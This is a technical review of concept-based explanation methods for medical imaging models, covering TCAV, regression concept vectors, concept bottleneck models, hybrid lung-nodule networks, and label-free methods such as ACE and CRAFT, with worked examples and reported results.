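# Concept explanations for medical imaging models, with and without concept labels

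## Concepts, labels and three claims an explanation can make

A concept explanation describes what a medical imaging model responds to in the words a clinician would use for the image, such as a spiculated margin on a lung nodule or a blue-white veil over a mole. Most other explanations of these models describe it in terms of pixels. Researchers have built concept explanations for skin images, CT scans, mammograms, chest radiographs and tissue slides. Some train a model to recognise the findings from images that people have labelled, while others search a model for recurring patterns and name them afterwards. These approaches need very different amounts of expert time, and it is unclear how much a trustworthy explanation requires.

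When a dermatologist gives a classifier a dermoscopy image (a magnified view of a skin lesion) and it returns "melanoma", the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the image by how much each region contributed to the output. If the left edge of the lesion is highlighted, the dermatologist knows where the classifier responded, but that edge may have dark streaks, an irregular pigment network and a bluish haze all at once, and the colour does not separate them. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about CT, where a heatmap concentrated on a nodule's boundary cannot tell spiculation (fine spikes) from lobulation (a bumpy outline). A concept explanation addresses what the classifier responded to. For the skin lesion, it might read "atypical pigment network: high;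 blue-white veil: high; streaks: low".

Even the location a heatmap highlights needs checking. Ali and colleagues cut the volume around each of 64 nodules into 512 blocks and blurred the blocks in the order ranked by Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method. The model's output fell no faster than when the blocks were blurred in random order, as it should have if the heatmap had found the regions that mattered. In the reverse test, which restored blocks to a blurred volume, Grad-CAM's order did worse than random order.

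In this literature, a concept is a property of an image that a person can name and a model can score. This broad definition covers both the sieve-like glands that pathologists look for in a tissue slide and a plastic ruler lying next to a mole.

### Explaining a finished model, or building a new one

Often the task is to explain a trained classifier without changing it. The explanation then starts from the classifier's activations, the numbers a neural network computes for an image at one of its internal layers. The lung network of Ali and colleagues, for instance, reduces each nodule to 256 numbers before classifying it, and nobody assigned a meaning to any individual number. One method is to look for a direction in the activations that separates images with a concept from images without it. This direction is called a concept activation vector (CAV).

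The alternative is to train a new model with the concepts built in. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts concept scores and then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. A CBM can explain its own diagnoses, but it doesn't help a hospital understand the classifier it already runs.

Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, warn that a model with built-in concepts still needs checking. They argue that a deep network that produces explanations alongside its predictions is still a black box, and that someone has to validate the explanations afterwards.

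### Where the knowledge of concepts comes from

The most expensive source of concepts is an expert who looks at each image and records whether each finding is present. Each of these records is a concept label, and a method that learns its concepts from such labels is a supervised method. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes a trade-off between annotation cost and interpretability, in which someone has to curate the labels but clinicians can then audit the explanation directly.

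Hospitals' existing radiology reports are a cheaper source of labels. A program can scan them for phrases such as "spiculated" or "no effusion" and turn these into labels without anyone reopening the images. But radiologists write down what seems worth mentioning, so the lack of any mention of a finding is only weak evidence that it was absent.

A vision-language model (VLM), which learns from images paired with text, can score concepts in images that have no reports. It converts the image and a phrase describing the concept each into a list of numbers, and the similarity of the two lists is the concept score. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, scored dermoscopic findings this way without training anything, then passed the findings as text to a language model for the diagnosis. Other researchers use a VLM's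 scores in place of human annotations. *CE-FAM* (2025) describes a "label-free" CBM that learns its concept scores from those of a VLM.

The quality of such scores depends on the VLM that produces them. In experiments by Patrício and colleagues, the general-purpose model CLIP and its biomedical counterpart BiomedCLIP did poorly and tended to predict "nevus" (an ordinary mole), while two models tuned on skin images did much better. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) reports a related weakness in retinal images. The VLM could identify clinically meaningful concepts, but how well the explanation located them varied by concept and dataset.

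Labeling images from a table of typical findings per disease takes even less work. An expert or a language model writes down once that melanomas tend to show an atypical network and a blue-white veil, and every image diagnosed as melanoma gets both labels. Many melanomas have no veil, so the labels are wrong for many images even when the table is right about the disease.

The last option, an annotation-free method, extracts concepts from a model or its data without concept labels. It can use clustering, factorisation or a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds activations from a few active units), and any names are added afterwards. Outside medicine, *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) finds concepts for each class of image without manual supervision and represents them as CAVs, so the use of a CAV does not necessarily mean that anyone labelled concepts. VLM scores fall in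 between, since nobody labels the images but somebody chooses the concept names in advance.

### Why expert labels are scarce, and why experts disagree

Ordinary care produces diagnoses as a by-product. In *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) assembled 10,015 images from twenty years of records at two sites. They could do this because pathologists had already examined more than half of the lesions, and follow-up, expert consensus or microscopy confirmed the diagnoses for the rest. Ordinary care rarely produces a structured record of which dermoscopic findings are present or absent, so someone has to create it afterwards. Labelling seven yes-or-no findings in each image would take a single reader about 70,000 judgements. Patrício and colleagues add that a conventional CBM needs retraining whenever someone adds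 a concept.

A single reader is not enough, either. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022) had five dermatologists assess the same 200 images, 99 of them melanomas. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Shiny white streaks had the highest kappa, at 0.55. Atypical pigment network and blue-white veil, both standard concepts in the dermoscopy papers, reached 0.42 and 0.35. Structureless brown areas had a kappa of 0.05, close to chance.

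Agreement was higher in *Dermoscopy of Melanomas on the Trunk and Extremities in Asians*, where two observers reached kappas between 0.554 and 0.804 on a similar list of features. The five dermatologists had between under five and more than ten years of dermoscopy experience, which may explain part of the gap. But experience can't remove all disagreement, because no test can settle whether a haze is blue and white enough to count as a veil in the way a biopsy can usually settle whether a lesion is a melanoma.

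Radiologists can disagree about whether a lesion is a nodule, even before they describe its features. In the large CT collection that Armato describes in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)*, 2,669 lesions were marked as nodules of 3 mm or more by at least one radiologist, but only 928 of these (34.7%) were marked that way by all four.

One response is to keep the disagreement in the label. If three of four readers rate a nodule's spiculation above 3 on a five-point scale, Ali and colleagues train their network to predict 0.75 for "above 3", whereas a majority vote would have given 1. This reflects the readers' ratings more accurately, but it does not make the finding better defined. When agreement between experts is only 0.05, it is unclear what would count as a model recognising the concept.

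### The image collections

Most of the evidence on concept explanations in medicine comes from a few public datasets, only some of which have concept labels.

- Derm7pt has over 2,000 clinical and dermoscopy images with concept labels for a seven-point melanoma checklist, according to its official page, *7-point criteria evaluation Database*.
- PH2 has 200 dermoscopic images, 160 of nevi and 40 of melanomas, with concept labels.
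- HAM10000 has 10,015 dermoscopic images in seven diagnostic classes. Tschandl and colleagues describe no concept labels for it, though Patrício and colleagues count it among the collections that have them, so any such labels are presumably a later addition.
- LIDC-IDRI has 1,018 chest CT scans from 1,010 patients, with up to four radiologists' ratings of nine characteristics per nodule, as *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation on Sub-Centimetre Pulmonary Nodules* describes. These ratings serve as concept labels.
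- CBIS-DDSM is the cleaned-up edition of an older mammography database that Lee, Gimenez and colleagues (2017) released in *A curated mammography data set for use in computer-aided detection and diagnosis*. Its concept labels, which *Mammography Datasets for Neural Networks* lists, give shape and margin for masses, and type and distribution for calcifications.
- CheXpert is a large collection of chest radiographs from Stanford. A program extracted most of its labels, such as "pleural effusion", from radiologists' reports.
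- MIMIC-CXR pairs chest radiographs from a Boston hospital with their free-text reports, and its labels likewise come from the text.

One of the nine ratings in LIDC-IDRI is the radiologist's estimate of malignancy, and Ali and colleagues use the average estimate as the diagnosis. This matters when interpreting results on the dataset, because the concept ratings and the diagnosis come from the same radiologists looking at the same scan, and the diagnosis is not based on a biopsy.

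### Recognition, use and coverage

An explanation such as "melanoma, because of an atypical pigment network" combines three claims. *Recognition* is the claim that a concept's score tracks the named clinical finding in new images. *Use* is the claim that the model's output depends on the concept. *Coverage* is the claim that the listed concepts include everything important to the model's output.

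Some notation shows why one of these claims can hold without the others. The classifier's output on image x is f(x), and the concept scores are s₁(x), …, sₖ(x). Recognition concerns how one score, sᵢ(x), compares with what a clinician sees in x, and does not involve f. Use concerns what happens to f(x) when the concept changes and everything else stays the same. Coverage concerns whether the k scores together determine f(x), up to a negligible remainder.

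Researchers usually measure recognition by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the finding than to a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Researchers also use the AUC for diagnoses, where the result can depend heavily on which new images they test. The network of Ali and colleagues separated malignant from benign nodules with an AUC of 0.94 on held-out LIDC-IDRI patients, but only 0.79 on a different CT collection.

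Now suppose that a detector of atypical pigment network, reading the melanoma classifier's activations, has an excellent AUC. The classifier may still ignore the network entirely. The information is there, and the diagnosis comes from something else. Ali and colleagues ran into a real case of this. Their model predicts eight radiological attributes with moderate and uneven accuracy and feeds them into the diagnosis, but it also keeps a second route from image to diagnosis that bypasses them. They overwrote the attribute scores with zeros, with the average over all patients, with other patients' scores, and with values from the radiologists' own ratings. Not one diagnosis flipped. (Training on the attributes did seem to help the network learn, which is a different matter from using them for a given patient.)

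Use can also hold without recognition. Suppose dermatologists often place a ruler beside lesions that worry them, and the classifier has learned to respond to the tick marks. An annotation-free method might well extract that pattern, and a hurried reader might name it "streaks". The diagnosis would depend on the pattern even though the name is wrong.

The ruler is an illustration, but *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* reports a similar case in a classifier that sorts endoscopy images into normal and abnormal. One explanation method indicated that the classifier treated instruments as a sign of a normal image. The researchers then cut instruments out of some images and pasted them into others. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 0.943 to 0.783, while accuracy on normal images rose from 0.949 to 0.967. Some of the fall could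 have occurred because tubes covered lesions, but the rise is harder to explain that way. A second explanation method, based on CAVs, had rated the instrument concept insignificant for the "normal" class, so an explanation method's result about whether a model uses a concept also needs an independent check.

Failures of coverage are the hardest to picture, because what is missing does not appear in the explanation. The classifier might recognise the veil correctly and depend on it, but still rely mostly on the ruler, which the explanation doesn't list. An explanation can also have good coverage while the other two claims fail. A few hundred patterns from the activations may together reproduce the output almost exactly, even though half of them have the wrong clinical name and some barely affect the output, so no single entry is safe to read to a patient.

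Certifying one of these claims here means supporting it with a test that it could have failed, not obtaining regulatory approval. This condition is easy to miss in practice. The network of Ali and colleagues scored 100% on the attribute "internal structure", which has four classes (soft tissue, fluid, fat and air). But every nodule in the test set belonged to the same class, so a program that always gave that answer would also have scored 100%. On calcification, the network was right 89.87% of the time, but only 44.93% when each class that occurred in the test set counted equally. Ali and colleagues point out both problems and do not take the perfect score as evidence that the network can tell the four classes apart.

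## Methods that learn concepts from labelled images

Explaining a finished classifier takes far fewer concept labels than building a new one around the concepts. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) can work with a few dozen example images per concept, while a concept bottleneck model normally needs a label for every concept in every training image. The extra labels give developers more control over how the model gets from image to diagnosis, though some recent medical models allow less of it.

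### Testing a finished classifier

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed TCAV for people who have a working network and do not want to retrain it. To test whether a melanoma classifier responds to blue-white veil, for example, a user collects one set of images that show the veil and another set, often picked at random, that do not. The images need not come from the classifier's training data. For some everyday concepts, Kim and colleagues found that 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

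The next step is to run both sets through the classifier and record the activations at one layer. If the layer outputs 256 numbers, each image becomes a point in a 256-dimensional space. A linear classifier fitted to these points finds the flat boundary that best separates the veil images from the others. The CAV is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the veil side. Moving an image's activations along the CAV raises the linear classifier's score for the veil.

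It remains to find out whether such a move changes the diagnosis. Write a(x) for the activations of image x, v for the CAV, and h for the rest of the network, which turns activations into a raw score for melanoma. The sensitivity of image x to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

If S(x) is positive, a tiny step towards the veil raises the melanoma score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this happens:

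TCAV = (number of melanoma images with S(x) > 0) / (number of melanoma images)

If five melanoma images have derivatives of +0.3, +0.1, −0.2, +0.4 and +0.05, the TCAV score is 0.8 because four of the five are positive. The score would still be 0.8 if all five derivatives were a hundred times smaller, so it measures how consistently a concept shifts the output in one direction, not how large the shift is. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages the derivatives, which gives 0.13 in this example.

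Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even two random ones. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random counterexamples each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the resulting TCAV scores differ from 0.5, the value expected if the direction is unrelated to the class. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which halves the significance threshold because they test two hypotheses. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* uses a variant that compares the concept's scores directly with those of random images. In a network that recognises zebras, the test of Kim and colleagues rejected a "dotted" concept that had scored high at one layer, and "striped" scored highest among the remaining concepts.

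The test doesn't show that the direction represents the concept it is named after. If all the veil images came from one clinic's camera, the CAV could partly encode the camera, and it would do so consistently in all 500 runs. Kim and colleagues give a harmless example of a CAV picking up an association. They used a CAV trained on pictures of chief executives to sort pictures of stripes, and the three closest matches were pinstripes. Later experiments have found more serious cases of unreliable CAVs.

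The TCAV paper's best evidence that the method detects which concepts a network uses comes from a controlled experiment. Four networks were trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, and how often the caption matched the picture varied between networks. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mostly on the picture, and the TCAV scores agreed. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture, and their TCAV scores for the picture were higher. Fifty crowd workers who saw heatmaps for two of the networks correctly picked whether the caption or the picture was more important 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Finding a direction that represents only one concept is much harder in skin lesions than in these captioned pictures,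 because the findings in a lesion overlap and tend to occur together.

The same work included the first medical trial, on a network that graded diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 to 4. At grade 4, the findings that doctors look for had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one scored low. At grade 1, a type of aneurysm that normally indicates a more severe grade also scored fairly high. This was consistent with a known error, because the network often graded mild disease as moderate. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that finding less weight at grade 1, but TCAV offers no way to do this. The evidence comes from only one network and one expert, and the trial is now mainly of historical interest.

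TCAV is designed to measure whether a model uses a concept, by taking the derivative of the output along the concept's direction. It also gives some evidence of whether the model recognises the concept, because anyone can check how well the linear classifier separates new images with the finding from those without it. TCAV doesn't show how much of the output the tested concepts explain together, because it scores each concept separately and the scores don't add up to the output. It also misses any concept that nobody thought to test.

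### Concepts that come as measurements

Many findings are matters of degree. A lesion has a diameter, and a label that only records "large" or "small" discards the difference between 7 mm and 20 mm. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, therefore replace the linear separator with a regression. Each example image comes with a measurement c(x), and the regression looks for a vector v that predicts it from the activations:

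c(x) = v · a(x) + error

This v, scaled to length 1, is a regression concept vector (RCV). It points in the direction in which the measurement increases fastest. The rest of the procedure is the same as in TCAV, with derivatives along the RCV.

For breast tissue, Graziani and colleagues measured the area and texture of cell nuclei, because pathologists grade tumours partly by how abnormal the nuclei look. They calculated area by counting the pixels inside the outlines of the nuclei, and texture with standard formulas. A person or a segmentation program has to draw the outlines, but nobody has to decide whether a nucleus counts as "enlarged", which removes one source of disagreement between readers. The approach doesn't work for a blue-white veil, because that label is itself a judgement. For concepts that nobody can measure from the image, Graziani and colleagues suggest using CAVs or other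 approaches instead.

They recommend measuring about 30 images or more, which is very few for a regression of this kind. A convolutional layer can produce millions of activations per image, and with more activations than images a linear regression can usually fit any set of measurements perfectly, random numbers included. Graziani and colleagues reduce the risk in two ways. They collapse each of the layer's feature maps into one number, and they add a penalty on large coefficients (ridge regression), so that v minimises

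Σ (c(x) − v · a(x))² + λ‖v‖²

where a larger λ means a stronger penalty. They report more accurate concept vectors as a result. The fit still needs checking on images that the regression has not seen.

This approach can usefully test whether a network is sensitive to things that ought not to matter. Graziani and colleagues give the example of a pathologist who expects colour differences between slides to have no influence on the classification. A large sensitivity to colour would then expose a fault. Sensitivity to the findings in the clinical guidelines is weaker evidence than it seems. Graziani and colleagues obtained explanations in line with the guidelines, but a network that relied on something correlated with nuclear size could have produced the same ones.

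An RCV addresses the same claims as a CAV, but recognition is measured by how well the regression predicts measurements in new images. An RCV cannot establish coverage either, and Graziani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can evaluate every possible concept.

### Building the diagnosis on the concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that analysing a network after training makes it hard to test whether a concept affects the diagnosis. Even when a direction in the activations predicts the concept well, it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only this concept changes.

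A CBM settles this through its architecture. One part of the model, g, turns the image into k concept scores, and a second part, f, turns those scores into a diagnosis:

diagnosis = f(g(x))

In this notation, f takes only the concept scores as input, not the image. A concept bottleneck model is simple to build if the concept labels exist. Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and train each unit to match its concept's label.

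Two losses guide the training. The concept loss L_C measures how far each score is from its label, and the diagnosis loss L_Y measures how far the output is from the correct diagnosis. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels and f learns to diagnose from the true labels. When the model is in use, f has to work with predicted scores that it never saw in training.
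- In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, so f can adapt to concepts that g predicts badly.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising L_Y + λ ΣL_C, where the sum runs over the concepts. With a large λ the concept labels dominate, and as λ approaches 0 the model turns into an ordinary network.

Joint training lets the diagnosis loss reshape the concept scores, which makes room for leakage.

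Koh and colleagues tested all three training methods on knee X-rays, with 36,369 data points. Radiologists had rated ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the models predicted the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The root-mean-square error was 0.418 for sequential and joint training and 0.435 for independent training, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary one. The knee is a favourable case, however, because radiologists grade severity from these same findings, so the list of concepts is unlikely to be missing much.

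The concept scores correlated with the radiologists' ratings at 0.84 on average. When Koh and colleagues predicted the ratings from an ordinary network with a linear probe, the kind of readout a CAV relies on, the correlation was 0.72. Training directly on the labels therefore improved recognition, and a network not trained on a concept may represent it too poorly for a CAV to find.

The bottleneck gives some protection against shortcuts such as the ruler next to a mole. Koh and colleagues tested this on a second dataset, of bird photographs, by pasting the birds onto new backgrounds. Each species always appeared in one type of scene during training, and the scenes were shuffled for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the CBMs misidentified between 48% and 50%. Many species share a wing colour, so the concept predictor had seen each colour against many backgrounds.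 The new backgrounds still affected the concept predictor, whose error rate was about 7%, compared with 3% on the original photographs.

### Overwriting a concept score

The practical appeal of a CBM is that a clinician can correct it. Imagine a skin CBM that gives a lesion scores of 0.9 for atypical pigment network, 0.2 for blue-white veil and 0.1 for streaks. Its second part is a logistic regression with weights 2, 3 and 1.5 and a bias of −2, so the total is

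2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.1 − 2 = 0.55

The logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts this into a melanoma probability of 0.63. A dermatologist who looks at the lesion sees an obvious veil and raises the second score to 1, which increases the total to 2.95 and the probability to 0.95. If she had instead set the first score to 0, the probability would have dropped to 0.22, so the model would not have predicted melanoma without the atypical network.

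Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on the knee X-rays by replacing predicted scores with the radiologists' ratings. Correcting two of the ten findings cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. That is a large gain for little work, but no clinician took part, and a real one could be rushed, or misled by the model's initial prediction.

How much a correction helps depends on how the model was trained. The independently trained model had the lowest error once all ten scores were replaced, presumably because it had learned to diagnose from true labels. A jointly trained model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when Koh and colleagues replaced its scores with the correct values, because those scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after. Corrections also helped less when f was linear than when it was a small neural network, even though both versions had been about equally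 accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference. Accuracy on the concepts and the diagnosis is therefore not enough to predict how a model will respond to corrections.

In a standard CBM, correcting one concept's score leaves the scores of related concepts unchanged. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) points out that these models typically treat concepts as independent, whereas findings on a chest radiograph often depend on one another. Some newer models link the concepts in a graph for this reason. Koh and colleagues also stress that changing a score shows what the model would predict, not what would happen to the patient if the finding itself changed.

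A strict CBM addresses use and coverage by design, because the scores alone determine the diagnosis. An individual concept may still go unused, but if f is linear, this is visible as a zero weight. These guarantees apply to the scores, and they extend to the clinical findings only if each score tracks its finding and contains no other information. The architecture ensures neither condition.

Careful labelling does not ensure that a model predicts concepts well. For the breast ultrasound labels in *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026), a radiologist and a sonographer with eight and nine years of experience worked independently, and a senior reader settled their disagreements. None of them saw the pathology, the final diagnosis or any model's predictions. This kept the concept labels more separate from the diagnosis than in LIDC-IDRI, where the same radiologists rated both the findings and the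 malignancy. Even so, *When Lower Harm Misleads* describes the concept predictions of its clinical models as weak. Other work, such as *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), trains CBMs on fewer labels.

### Suspicion without a listed finding

A strict CBM gives the same diagnosis to any two images with identical concept scores, whatever else they show. This hardly matters for the knee, but it may matter in breast imaging, where radiologists also record an overall level of suspicion using BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's standard vocabulary and scale. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* that this rating can reflect a clinician's intuition or concern, based on subtle cues, even when each feature looks benign. If a radiologist still wants a biopsy of a mass with a regular shape,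 a well-defined margin and no shadow behind it, none of the scores in a standard CBM records her reason.

The ultrasound vocabulary has 15 findings. Adding a sixteenth called "looks worrying" would let the model represent the suspicion as a concept, but the explanation "suspicious because it looks worrying" only repeats the diagnosis.

Harmanani and colleagues offer this argument as motivation for their own model and do not test it directly. The closest evidence is their experiment with adding a strict bottleneck to an image classifier. The AUC fell from 0.935 to 0.918 on breast ultrasound and from 0.824 to 0.818 on mammograms. The standard deviations were around 0.01 for ultrasound and up to 0.025 for mammograms, so neither drop is clearly distinguishable from noise. On bird photographs, accuracy fell much more, from 85.7% to 67.0%. Even a clear drop would have two possible causes, because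 a bottleneck loses information both when the list of findings is too short and when the model predicts those findings badly. A direct test would compare models with and without the bottleneck on cancers whose listed features all looked benign.

Their own model, MedCBR, has no strict bottleneck. An image encoder feeds two separate outputs, one for the findings and one for cancer. A language model takes both, along with the relevant text of the BI-RADS guideline, and writes an explanation. The AUC was 0.942 on ultrasound and 0.840 on mammograms, slightly above the unrestricted classifier. Because the cancer output uses the image features directly, it can respond to cues that have no name. For the same reason, correcting a finding changes the findings that the language model explains but not the cancer probability. Koh and colleagues had already noted this drawback in models that predict concepts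 as a side task. MedCBR's design therefore addresses recognition, but not use or coverage. If the model responds to an unnamed cue, the explanation can still cite only the listed findings.

The written explanations can sound convincing whether or not the findings are right. A radiologist rated how well the explanations of 20 cases interpreted each finding, combined the findings and chose a BI-RADS category. On ultrasound, the medical VLM MedGemma, which received the image and the guideline but no separately predicted findings, scored between 99% and 100% on all three but detected 35% of the cancers. MedCBR scored lower on all three, between 86% and 98%, but detected 82.5%. Harmanani and colleagues suspect that the off-the-shelf models name whichever findings give the simplest explanation, even when the image provides little evidence for those findings.

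### A second route to the diagnosis

A model can also keep the concepts in the calculation and add a direct path from image to diagnosis for whatever they miss. Koh and colleagues warned that this spoils interventions, because the direct path may carry information about the same concept that the clinician is trying to correct. The lung nodule network of Ali and colleagues, published in September 2026, is a hybrid of this type. Its design helps explain why overwriting the concept scores flipped no diagnosis.

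The 256 numbers that the network computes for a nodule come from two cubes of the CT scan centred on it, one 64 mm wide and the other 96 mm. Of the eight attributes that it predicts from them, six have ratings from 1 to 5 and two are categories, which makes 16 numbers in total. The malignancy score, before conversion to a probability, is then

total = direct score + w × concept score

The direct score comes from the 256 numbers, the concept score comes from the 16, and w is a weight that the network learns, starting at about 0.35. Nothing in the training forces the concept score to affect the prediction. When Ali and colleagues replaced all 16 numbers with zeros, the predicted probability changed by an average of 0.25 percentage points. When they used values taken from the radiologists' ratings instead, it changed by 0.03 points.

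Recognition was uneven. On 158 test nodules, Ali and colleagues compared the six rated attributes with the radiologists' ratings, using a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

| Attribute | Weighted kappa | Exact match | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtlety | 0.57 | 49% | 88% |
| Spiculation | 0.52 | 65% | 91% |
| Lobulation | 0.42 | 62% | 91% |
| Margin | 0.38 | 46% | 84% |
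| Texture | 0.23 | 61% | 84% |
| Sphericity | 0.19 | 47% | 94% |

Sphericity has the best result in the last column but the worst kappa. This can happen when most nodules have similar ratings, because a model that always guesses near the middle will rarely be off by more than a point. Subtlety, which describes how hard the nodule is to spot, has the best kappa. All these figures come from held-out LIDC-IDRI patients, so they do not show whether the attribute scores are as accurate at other hospitals.

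The network correctly classified 41 of the 47 malignant nodules in this test set and 97 of the 111 benign ones. On the second CT collection, it missed 27 of 74 malignant nodules. Both tests excluded every nodule with an average malignancy rating between 2 and 4 on the five-point scale. In LIDC-IDRI, this removed 1,558 of 2,664 nodules (58.5%). Radiologists were unsure or divided about these nodules, so an explanation would be most useful to doctors here.

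Ali and colleagues also found that the attribute scores were less accurate for misclassified nodules, with an average error of 0.182 compared with 0.130 for the rest. The diagnoses barely change when the attribute scores do, so a likelier explanation than poor scores causing wrong diagnoses is that some nodules are hard both to score and to diagnose.

They also trained versions of the network with parts removed, which gives a rough idea of how much a strict bottleneck would have reduced performance. On the validation set, the full network had an AUC of 0.952, a version that used only the direct route had 0.953, and a version that diagnosed from the attributes alone had 0.944. The difference was larger at a threshold that caught at least 90% of malignant nodules. The full network then correctly classified 89.5% of the benign nodules and the attributes-only version 80.7%, or ten more false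 alarms among 114 benign nodules. These results come from a single training run and a small validation set, so the true difference could be quite different. Some clinicians might accept ten extra false alarms in return for a diagnosis based entirely on eight attributes they can inspect.

The hybrid's design addresses only recognition. The network can use the attributes in its diagnosis but does not have to, and the direct route means that coverage cannot be guaranteed, which Ali and colleagues acknowledge when they warn against reading the attributes as a complete causal explanation. The attributes-only version would restore both use and coverage, but only for its scores. Like the full network, it was trained on the attributes and the diagnosis together, so its score for "spiculation" could have come to include more than spiculation.

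## Methods that find concepts without labels

TCAV and CBMs are limited to concepts listed in advance, so they can miss an unlisted one, such as a ruler beside a mole. Annotation-free methods look for recurring patterns instead, mostly by clustering, matrix factorisation or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers developed the best-known versions on everyday photographs and text, so much of the evidence about how they behave comes from outside medicine.

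### Clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, built a method called ACE on top of TCAV. ACE needs a trained classifier and some images of one class (50 in their experiments), and it returns a ranked list of groups of image pieces. It has five steps:

1. An algorithm divides each image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels. It does this three times, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch both whole objects and fine textures.
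2. Each segment, resized to fit the classifier's input, goes through the classifier, and ACE records the activations at one layer.
3. K-means clustering sorts the segments into 25 groups, so that segments with similar activations end up together.
4. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each group and discards the rest. It also drops groups whose segments come from very few images.
5. Each remaining group serves as a set of concept examples for TCAV, and ACE ranks the groups by their TCAV scores.

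These methods can find concepts that a user of TCAV might never have thought to collect pictures of. In a network trained on everyday photographs, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

The fourth step keeps at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments that 50 images yield. Some of this loss is deliberate, because a patch of grass in a single photograph of a police van is not a useful concept. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless raises the loss as a concern. It seems more worrying in medicine, where a finding that appears in only two of 50 images could be decisive for those two patients.

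Resizing the segments can also distort the result. Most segments are small and irregular, while the classifier needs a full image of fixed size. The main text of the ACE paper describes stretching each segment to that size regardless of its proportions, and the appendix describes padding it with grey. Stretching makes a 4 mm dot and a 12 mm blotch of the same colour look alike, so ACE may group them together even if the classifier responds to them very differently in a whole image. It can also turn a narrow streak into a blob. Padding surrounds the segment with a sharp outline and a flat grey area, both absent from the classifier's training images, so two unrelated segments with similar outlines could have similar activations.

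Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure works best with classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and proportion. This condition is hard for a lung nodule classifier to meet, because its predictions should depend on nodule size. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) proposes an alternative that preserves scale. In one of its comparisons, ACE's best run returned about ten valid concepts on average, but only half were meaningful.

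ACE can also return the same concept several times. Ghorbani and colleagues found separate groups for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, all with similarly high scores. They could not tell whether the network represents these surfaces differently or the groups should be merged.

### Splitting activations into parts

K-means puts each segment in exactly one group. This works better for an object such as a jersey than for the edge of a skin lesion, where several findings can overlap. Matrix factorisation allows a region to contain several concepts in different amounts.

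CRAFT, developed by Fel and colleagues, uses rectangular crops instead of segments. Modern classifiers are often trained on resized crops, so these are closer to the training data than a segment on a grey background, although resizing still changes their scale. CRAFT takes crops from all images that the model assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies. Fel and colleagues warn that using only correctly classified images could hide the model's biases.

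The activations of the crops form a table A, with one row per region and one column per activation. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

A ≈ UV, with no negative numbers in U or V

Each row of V is a concept direction, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a region contains. The algorithm adjusts U and V to minimise the squared error ‖A − UV‖². It requires non-negative activations, which many networks guarantee by setting negative values to zero.

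Suppose a layer has three activations and the user asks for two concepts. NMF might find the directions (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), with the following amounts:

| Region | Activations | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (4, 3, 3) | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | (1, 6, 2.5) | 0.5 | 2 |

For region 3, 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (4, 3, 3). The algorithm is given only the activations and the number of concepts, and it works out the concepts and their amounts in each region. Because the amounts can't be negative, concepts can't cancel each other out, so the algorithm tends to find parts of an image.

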